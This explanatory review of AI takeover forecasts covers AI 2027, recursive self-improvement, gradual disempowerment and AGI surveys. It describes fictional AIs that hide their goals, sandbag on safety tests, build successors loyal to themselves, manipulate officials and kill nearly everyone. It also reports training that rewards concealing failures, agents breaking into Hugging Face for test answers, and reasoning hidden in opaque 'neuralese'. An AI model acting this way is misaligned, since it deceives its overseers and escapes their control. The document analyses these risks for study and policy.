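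Critics who expect a sudden change give most weight to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that improving an AI's design can't remove external obstacles, such as the time it takes to run experiments on people or change a law. They also thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled in speed, which makes their second claim harder to defend but doesn't affect the first.

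AI as Normal Technology also proposes testing its framework by whether the public reaction leads companies to change their behavior. The early signs are mixed, since OpenAI shelved one model over safety concerns but released the next one in November.

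## The argument that AI could take over within a few years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could take over in about five years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. They and three co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. They wanted it to be specific enough for others to check later.

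The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 it splits into a "race" ending, where AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending, where people stay in control.

### From automated coding to takeover

OpenBrain builds AI that can write code, uses it to automate AI research, and has superintelligence nine months later:

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with people alone |
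|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist researchers | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | Code better than the best engineer | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with people giving advice | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Outperform the best people by far at every cognitive task | Not stated |

A speed of 4 means that one week of research with AI produces as much progress as four weeks without it.

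The September model, Agent-4, has goals that its makers didn't intend, and it hides them. OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 builds to serve its own goals instead of the company's. Some researchers become suspicious, but in the race ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind.

Agent-5 then gains authority mostly by being useful. It advises senior officials, and in 2028 it directs special economic zones where robots and people build more robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a joint successor, which is secretly loyal to neither country. The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

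In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with its AI still following orders. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, gives those orders. Everyone else is left with very little authority, even though AI hasn't taken over.

Robots come late in both of the scenario's endings. In the race ending, people's last plausible chance of keeping control comes around December 2027, before the robot factories exist. Goldberg's argument that robots lack training data therefore doesn't apply to the first half of the scenario, which takes place almost entirely in data centres and offices.

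### Fifteen million researchers waiting for a computer

AI researchers that think quickly still have to wait for their experiments. Testing a new way to train a model takes a lot of computing power, and running more copies of an agent doesn't supply any. The scenario allows for this. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to

300,000 × 50 = 15 million human researchers

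yet progress in algorithms is only 50 times as fast. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding computing power, which OpenBrain can't do any faster than before. In June, when algorithms are improving at 10 times the old speed, overall progress is therefore only about 5 times as fast.

Even 50 times may be far too high. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of research time is spent on experiments that nobody can shorten, research can never be more than 10 times as fast. Proponents reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *AI 2027* accepts that speedups above about 25 times would require AI far better than the best people at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them.

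This skill, which researchers call taste, is probably the weakest point in the first half of the scenario on present evidence. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its 2026 models. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests this is because agents do well where they can try many ideas cheaply, such as new wordings for a prompt, but testing whether a change to a model's main training will work at full scale is slow and expensive. That may also make taste hard to teach, since a model gets few chances to learn which of its large-scale ideas were good.

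### A loop that fades and a loop that grows

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that builds its successors unaided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term for this reason. It examines whether AI could reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, computing power and every other outside input stay fixed.

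The answer depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research more productive, but each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half the computing power to train an equally good model. If A rises by 1%, suppose the flow of new improvements rises by E%. Then each doubling of A takes

2^(1 − E)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first five go like this:

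| E | Months for each doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |

When E is 0.5, AI still improves itself, but the feedback loop weakens because improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. When E is 1.5, the loop strengthens, and A would become infinite after 41 months if nothing intervened. This is roughly what economists mean by an "intelligence explosion".

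In reality, E would fall as researchers ran short of data, computing power or good ideas. *AI 2027* gives an example in which research goes 100 times as fast, but the cost of training a model halves only 5 to 10 times before progress levels off. Training would still become 32 to about 1,000 times cheaper within months.

E has two parts:

E = (help from earlier algorithms) + (effect of algorithms on AI's abilities × effect of those abilities on research)

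The first part is well below 1 in older industries such as farming and computer chips, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Suppose it is 0.4 in AI, and a 1% gain in algorithms makes models 0.5% more capable. The loop would then grow only if a 1% gain in capability produced more than 1.2% more research, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1. So even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, though the loop could also start to grow while people were still doing part of the work.

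### Nine per cent, when the loop needs fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated which kind of loop exists now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it 4 times as productive.

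By these numbers, AI is speeding up research, but the feedback loop would fade if outside inputs such as computers and staff stopped growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed by October is compatible with this, since such a loop still adds speed while a company keeps increasing those inputs.

The gap between 9 and 15 is weak reassurance, though. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are often unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. In a July note on METR's website, two of them called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Anthropic similarly says that AI can't yet develop its own successor without people and may never do so, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

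AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

A growing feedback loop might also produce AI that is excellent at AI research but ordinary at everything else. *AI 2027* puts only about four months between an AI that surpasses people at AI research and one that surpasses them at everything, including politics and engineering. It assumes that the first system could quickly teach itself other subjects from available material. This is plausible for subjects with good textbooks and quick feedback, but much less plausible for running a factory or a government ministry.

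### Training for what the grader can see

The scenario's account of hidden goals starts with ordinary training. If an agent's experiment fails, an honest report might earn 4 points out of 10, while a report that conceals the failure might earn 8 if the grader doesn't notice. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent learns to be honest only where the grader can check, and otherwise learns to look honest.

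In Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, this produces flattery and some concealed failures, but no plotting. Agent-4 has had far more training on long, difficult tasks. It develops drives to succeed at research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and hundreds of thousands of its copies work together against the company.

The first half of this account already has good support. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to steal the answers to a test they were taking. METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly sought information about how the test's scorer worked. In either case, they prioritized a test over the limits people had set, roughly as Agent-3 does.

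Nothing comparable supports the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4. An agent that cheats on a test may have no long-term plan, let alone one it shares with its copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this part of the scenario speculation and acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what goals advanced AI would have. They reply that companies are training agents on increasingly long tasks, and that an agent that can pursue a goal for months has more reason to gather resources and avoid interruption.

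The scenario also depends on people being unable to read the AI's reasoning. Current models do much of their reasoning in ordinary words. Agent-3 and Agent-4 pass themselves long lists of numbers, which *AI 2027* calls "neuralese". A word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese could carry over 1,000 times as much, so companies would have a strong reason to adopt it. As far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew in April 2025, no leading company had used it in its best models, because it made training less efficient. They expected the benefits to outweigh this drawback by April 2027. If AI still reasons mostly in honest English when it automates research, they write, misalignment will be "much easier to notice" and their story would be more optimistic.

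### Six votes to four

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers do notice warning signs. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been holding back. Probes that monitor its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception. But the probes often give false alarms, and each sign could have an innocent explanation. The committee therefore has to decide whether to act on inconclusive evidence of a disaster, knowing that OpenBrain would almost certainly lose its lead if it did.

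Narayanan and Kapoor would object to OpenBrain's decision, before the vote, to put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity and much of its daily operation without establishing that it can be trusted. A company that had limited the system's access would have a much easier choice. The reply is that Agent-4 is better at these jobs than any person, and OpenBrain fears Chinese hackers more than its own AI.

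The voluntary pauses of 2026 are some evidence that real companies are more careful than OpenBrain. But a break-in at another company is much harder to explain away than an odd result in a safety test.

According to experts cited by Fortune, no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The real race appears to be closer than the one in *AI 2027*, which put the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the actual lead was between zero and two months. A company six months ahead could pause for three months and stay in front, but a pause that long would cost a company its lead if it were only one month ahead.

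In the slowdown ending, the government largely removes this problem. It effectively closes the AI projects of five American rivals and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain can then use a safer model, even though it speeds up research 20 times instead of 70. Its researchers also question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another. These steps take a few weeks and require cooperation from companies that have good reason to sue.

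Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. In July 2026 their group called for a deal between the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under this "verified slowdown", companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a single year, reaching it in about 2040.

After the vote in the race ending, Agent-5 influences officials by giving them excellent advice, trading favours and supplying evidence that it is safe and that China is the real danger, which many of them already believe. The scenario deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Politicians usually find it difficult to dismiss an adviser who keeps being right, so this kind of influence is one of the more believable parts of the scenario.

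### A million robots a month

The pace of the robot economy is much harder to believe. In the slowdown ending, robot production is on course for a million a month by mid-2028, and in the race ending it reaches that rate by the end of the year. 1X's first factory can make up to 10,000 home robots a year, so production would have to reach 1,200 times that rate within about two years.

*AI 2027* starts from the US car industry, which makes about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of its factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the conversion would be faster than any in the past. They think it could work because superintelligent AI would design the robots, follow up with every supplier by phone and tell each worker which part to fit where. They also point out that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so robots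 that build robot factories might double their numbers about once a year.

Good instructions don't make concrete set faster or machine tools arrive sooner. The scenario also assumes that superintelligent engineers would need much less real-world data than human engineers would to make robots work, and that companies such as Tesla will have built large fleets of robots by 2027.

If building the robots took 15 years instead of two, the AI would have to delay the massacre at the end of the scenario, because without human workers it would soon lose its electricity. People would also have more time to notice something wrong. But Agent-5 gains its authority by giving advice and getting official permission, and it could keep that authority while people still drove the lorries and ran the power stations. Slow robot production is therefore a strong objection to the scenario's 2030 ending, but only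 a partial objection to people losing control in 2027 or 2028.

### How the dates have held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They never said that all this would probably happen by 2027. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between making a scenario likely and making it detailed, since each added detail could be wrong.

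Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 themselves in February 2026. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
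| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category, which gives a lower figure, because nearly half the individual predictions concerned computing power. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but this is a weaker test because phrases such as "struggle to get widespread usage" are easy to satisfy.

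One of the least accurate predictions was of how much AI would speed up research, the quantity on which the whole argument depends. The error came partly from the starting point. The AI Futures Project explains that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as that original estimate.

A slower pace stretches the timetable. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which runs from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace:

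- 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or the end of 2027
- 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or mid-2029

After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts were later still. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. So even Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, thought superintelligence was about as likely to arrive after 2030 as before it.

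The evidence since then is mixed. A version of their model that matches the scenario's speed implies that by the end of 2026, AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The longest tasks Naam cites from METR's chart at that success rate take a person four hours, for an AI model from early 2026. To reach 120 hours by December, task length would have had to double about every eight weeks, more than twice as fast as its recent trend.

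AI research may be speeding up at least as fast as the scenario predicted. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was also 1.9, but it measured overall progress, which includes gains from computing power. If computing power still supplied half of progress at its old rate, algorithms would have had to improve about 2.8 times as fast to produce METR's result, although AI wasn't the only cause. The estimate covers one company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence, but it is the best reason to take the scenario more seriously now than its grade for 2025 suggests.

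Sceptics have also made testable predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The attack on Hugging Face already makes the first prediction hard to defend. The second depends on what counts as meaningful, and it still held in September 2026 under Cunningham and colleagues' stricter test.

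## How control could be lost gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand tasks over to AI one at a time, usually for a good reason, until people could no longer change where society was heading. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, people lose control to an AI that hides its goals from its makers.

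Shared control could be a step toward losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes one way this could happen. Workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output drifts from what people value, important work will get worse by human standards even though people took part in all of it.

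### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. The first is deliberate control, through voting and choosing what to buy. The second comes from institutions' need for people. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

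AI could weaken both kinds in three areas:

- **The economy.** A company that needs few workers has little reason to pay or please them. People who earn less also have less influence as customers.
- **The state.** If most tax comes from AI companies, a government depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and often answer less to their people. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the risk of refused orders.
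- **Culture.** People have always had to produce and pass on ideas themselves, so an ideology that killed or impoverished its followers tended to die out. AI could keep producing and spreading such an ideology whatever happened to them.

Each change makes the others more likely. A rich AI company can lobby for looser rules, which let it replace more workers. Those workers then have less money and bargaining power to oppose the next change.

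The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Citizens may be able to keep their influence if their institutions are strong before the government stops needing their taxes.

### Why assistants become agents

An obvious safeguard is to have AI only give advice and let people act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote widely about AI risk, proposed this in the early 2010s under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

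Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement is unstable for two reasons. The first is economic. People want results, and advice is only a means to them. Human oversight also slows the work, as code review does, so a trading firm that removes its human supervisors gains a large advantage over one that keeps them. The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program that can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or look something up will usually give better answers than one that has to work with whatever it receives. An agent can also behave as a tool and only give advice whenever that works best.

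The second reason is less certain than the first. Modern language models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action. But companies have since built agents on top of those models, much as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, explains this by saying that users want agents and selling them makes business sense.

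Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in particular fields. In programming, though, AI tools took only a few years to go from suggesting a line of code to running for hours.

### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) explains how AI could serve institutions faithfully and still lead them away from what people want. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that can be measured quickly. For example, it is much easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime, because discouraging people from reporting crime also lowers the figure. People can correct the measure when they notice the problem. But as the systems get more complicated, people will need AI to work out a better measure, and that AI will also be pursuing something measurable.

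He does not expect a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the early signs would look like ordinary corporate lobbying.

Christiano also describes a second, more sudden failure, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems are useful and well behaved until people depend on them too much to recover if many fail together. Leaders might then give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume that systems seek influence, which makes their argument easier to accept. But they have more to explain, because they must show why people would fail to correct the problem when nothing is deliberately resisting them.

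### A council hands over its hardship grants

Suppose a city council decides 20,000 applications a year for emergency grants. Each takes a caseworker three hours, and a caseworker works 1,500 hours a year, so the council employs 40 of them. At £40,000 each, they cost £1.6 million. It then brings in AI in stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do | Caseworkers | Needed to decide by hand again |
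|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises each file | Decide every case, in two hours | 27 | 40 |
| 2 | Recommends a decision | Approve or reject it, in half an hour | 7 | 40 |
| 3 | Decides | Re-examine one case in 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 4 | Decides, checks itself and drafts the eligibility rules | One manager signs the rules | 0 | 120 |

The last column jumps at stage 3 because applications triple to 60,000. Answers now arrive within minutes, and applicants have AI assistants that fill in the forms.

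If each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year, the council can return to 40 caseworkers within a year from stage 1 and within two years from stage 2, for the same £1.6 million a year as before. From stage 3, rebuilding would take three years (6 caseworkers become 18, then 54, then 162) and require £4.8 million a year, three times the most the council had ever spent on the service. Reversal becomes too expensive at stage 3, although nobody at the council decided that it should. At stage 4, no experienced caseworkers remain to train new ones.

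The council probably judges the software by its cost per case and by how many applicants win an appeal. A refusal letter that discourages people from appealing reduces the number of successful appeals as much as a correct decision does. By stage 4, hardly anyone at the council would know enough about the cases to notice.

The council could still switch the software off in a minute, but 60,000 households a year would then get no decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given moment from losing it permanently, which also requires that people have no realistic way to restore it. By that test, the council's loss is not permanent, because the council could raise taxes and hire caseworkers from another city. But if every city reached stage 4 in the same decade, no other city would have caseworkers to hire.

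Keeping some cases for people would help. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when they delegate tasks to AI. In the model, dependence sets in abruptly once AI is capable enough, and recovery is then extremely slow, but doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill. The 20% figure comes from the model's equations, so employers shouldn't treat it as tested. For the council at stage 3, deciding a fifth of cases by hand would take 24 caseworkers instead of 6 and cost an extra £720,000 a year. The council could then reach 120 caseworkers in two years, though it would still have to find the £4.8 million.

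### Owners, taxes and kings

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, offers the most detailed objections. He accepts that wages could disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. If AI does all the work and earns no wage, all 100 go to the owners, who are still people. A government could tax half of that and share it out. Without such a tax, a few people would end up with nearly everything, which would concentrate human power but not end it.

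He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if their AI is aligned. They would have honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would be a small enough group to reach an agreement. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

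Defenders of the argument reply that an AI can do what its developers want and still serve an institution rather than any person, even the one nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Defenders also argue that living on dividends or benefits makes people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but someone who can't sell her work has nothing to fall back on if she loses those payments.

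Davidson is probably right that the case is much weaker for presidents and chief executives than for everyone else. Everyone else could still lose power, though that wouldn't be a takeover. The example of kings supports him in one respect, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as the public noticing and organising against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than those workers did. He also expects the United States, the European Union and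 China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes one smooth worldwide decline unlikely.

This is a good reason to doubt that control would be lost smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect a different outcome. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the harm is still hard to see.

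Laws could require human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support human oversight but doubt such laws would be enough, because companies and countries that avoid them gain an advantage. A badly written law would also achieve little. If it required a signature on each of the council's 60,000 decisions, and the council gave the job to one manager, she would have a minute and a half for each. A law that set a minimum time per case, or a minimum number of trained staff, would be harder to satisfy without real review.

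Davidson's best objection may be that a gradual decline gives people time to study the problem as it develops and respond with better tools than they have now. But Christiano warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that alarms them into doing more. The extra years also don't help the council, because by stage 4 it has lost the staff who could have used them.

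Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt the full version of the argument for the years to 2030, because that version requires AI to replace most of the work that institutions depend on. A single organisation could reach the council's third stage much sooner.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since a well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than the people it replaces. If the council's software finds more of the families who need help, those families are better off. But the council can't be sure the software will keep doing this, so it has a reason to spend money on staying able to take the decisions back.

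### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this process in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, by looking at which groups can settle a decision if their members agree. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten possible trios. If AI systems hold two seats, only one trio is entirely human, so the people can get their way without an AI's vote only if all three agree. If AI systems hold three seats, no trio is entirely human, and one is entirely AI.

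Their measures track how many such groups exist, how small they can be and who is in them. In the end state, a single smallest group decides everything. That group could be one dictator, so who is in it matters as much as its size.

AI can also reduce human influence without having a vote. If software picks two proposals out of fifty and five people vote on them, every possible majority is made up of people, but the software has already ruled out 48 options. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and an auditor who counted only votes would miss it.

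*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar idea to one person with an AI adviser. Its index is what she could have achieved alone at the start minus what her choices can be expected to achieve now, with both judged by her original goals. If the first is worth 70 points and the second 60, the adviser has left her 10 points worse off. The paper leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes her goals, which is the main worry about culture.

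Disempowerment is harder to measure in a real society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* collects such data. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that adoption figures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer whose AI writes all her code may still be getting exactly the program she wanted.

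### Telling a healthy arrangement from a declining one

More useful evidence would come from testing whether people can still change the result. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers cases that they ought to reject, to see whether they are rubber-stamping. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. The council could combine these with some tests of its own:

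| Test | Healthy shared control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Slip 100 wrong decisions into the caseworkers' queue | They catch most of them | They approve nearly all of them |
| Run the service without AI for a week | It is slow, but urgent cases get correct decisions | Nobody can decide a case |
| Change the eligibility rules after an election | The households that get grants change as voters intended | The rules change and the outcomes hardly do |
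| Ask who drafted the options the council voted on | People wrote some of them and can explain what they rejected | Software wrote them all, and nobody knows what it left out |
| See what happens when staff go on strike | Managers have to negotiate | Managers barely notice |

One bad result could just be due to poor training or a badly drafted rule. Results that get worse every year, while costs fall and satisfaction scores rise, would be much stronger evidence of the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The council should hold the week without AI at stage 2, when it can still act on the result.

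## What the forecasts say and how far to trust them

A forecast about advanced AI may concern when machines will reach some level of ability, whether people will keep authority over them, or whether AI systems will permanently take authority over society. If a city council lets software decide who gets hardship grants, the first question is when the software will decide cases as well as a caseworker does. The second is whether the council can still change the rules or take the work back. In a takeover, people across society would permanently lose the power to do either.

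Nearly all published forecasts estimate only when AI will match human abilities. A machine can match people at a job and still stop when told to, so a date for AGI is not necessarily a date for losing control, though people often treat it as one.

### Dates from 2028 to 2098

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026.

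AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its latest results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but the researchers had answered the survey in December 2024. Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus, and the dates below come from its list of questions in late July 2026.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date with a 50% chance |
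|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first "general AI" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, broad knowledge tests and a programming test, and can assemble a model car from instructions | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
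| FRI's experts, AGI | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines that could do it better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

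Much of this 70-year spread comes from how the questions were worded. Both AI Impacts dates come from one survey, but the date for every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too, and according to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the dates differ. Respondents may picture a laboratory test when they read "task" and a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation".

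Slow progress in robot hands could delay Metaculus's 2032 date because of the model car requirement, even if software could already do every office job. FRI's definition leaves out physical work, so a household could have AGI by that definition on its laptop and still need a remote operator to fold its shirts. A footnote to FRI's post gives another definition of AGI, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

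On a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of respondents said it exists. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to check how a forecast defines AGI before quoting its date.

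The forecasts also depend on who responds. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got answers from about 10% of the researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. At the time of the survey, METR's time horizon for the best model in its table was about 40 minutes. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, warns that surveys may also have the opposite bias and overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

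Individual forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks people who have published several AGI dates. In 2025, only one of them moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have been responding sensibly to the same evidence, but if so, ten of their forecasts are worth much less than ten independent ones. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved its dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Judging by the title of its November update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the project expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

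### From 80% before 2100 to 40% by 2050

The figure of 2050 for FRI's experts is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. FRI asked for two numbers. The first was the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert's answer was 80%. The second was the year in which this would happen if it did happen. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance by each date:

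- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The panel puts the chance that AGI, as FRI defines it, will arrive by 2050 below 50%. For 2030, the figures imply only that the chance is below 20%.

Multiplying medians is approximate because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Here are three invented experts:

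| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own results is 27%. FRI could remove this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

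The question also concerns the panel's opinion, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. FRI once had to correct a mistake of this kind. Its first survey asked panelists to predict what share of them would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The answer was 23%, which readers could easily mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if every panelist were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", they would all see no chance of a majority choosing it. FRI revised its report after criticism in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

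### Estimates of extinction and disempowerment

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known attempt to forecast the worst outcomes. From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%.

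*The Extinction Tournament*, a review of the results, points out that humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't reveal whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. The experts put the chance of avoiding extinction by AI at 97%, and the superforecasters put it at 99.6%. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would, after seeing humanity survive, favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

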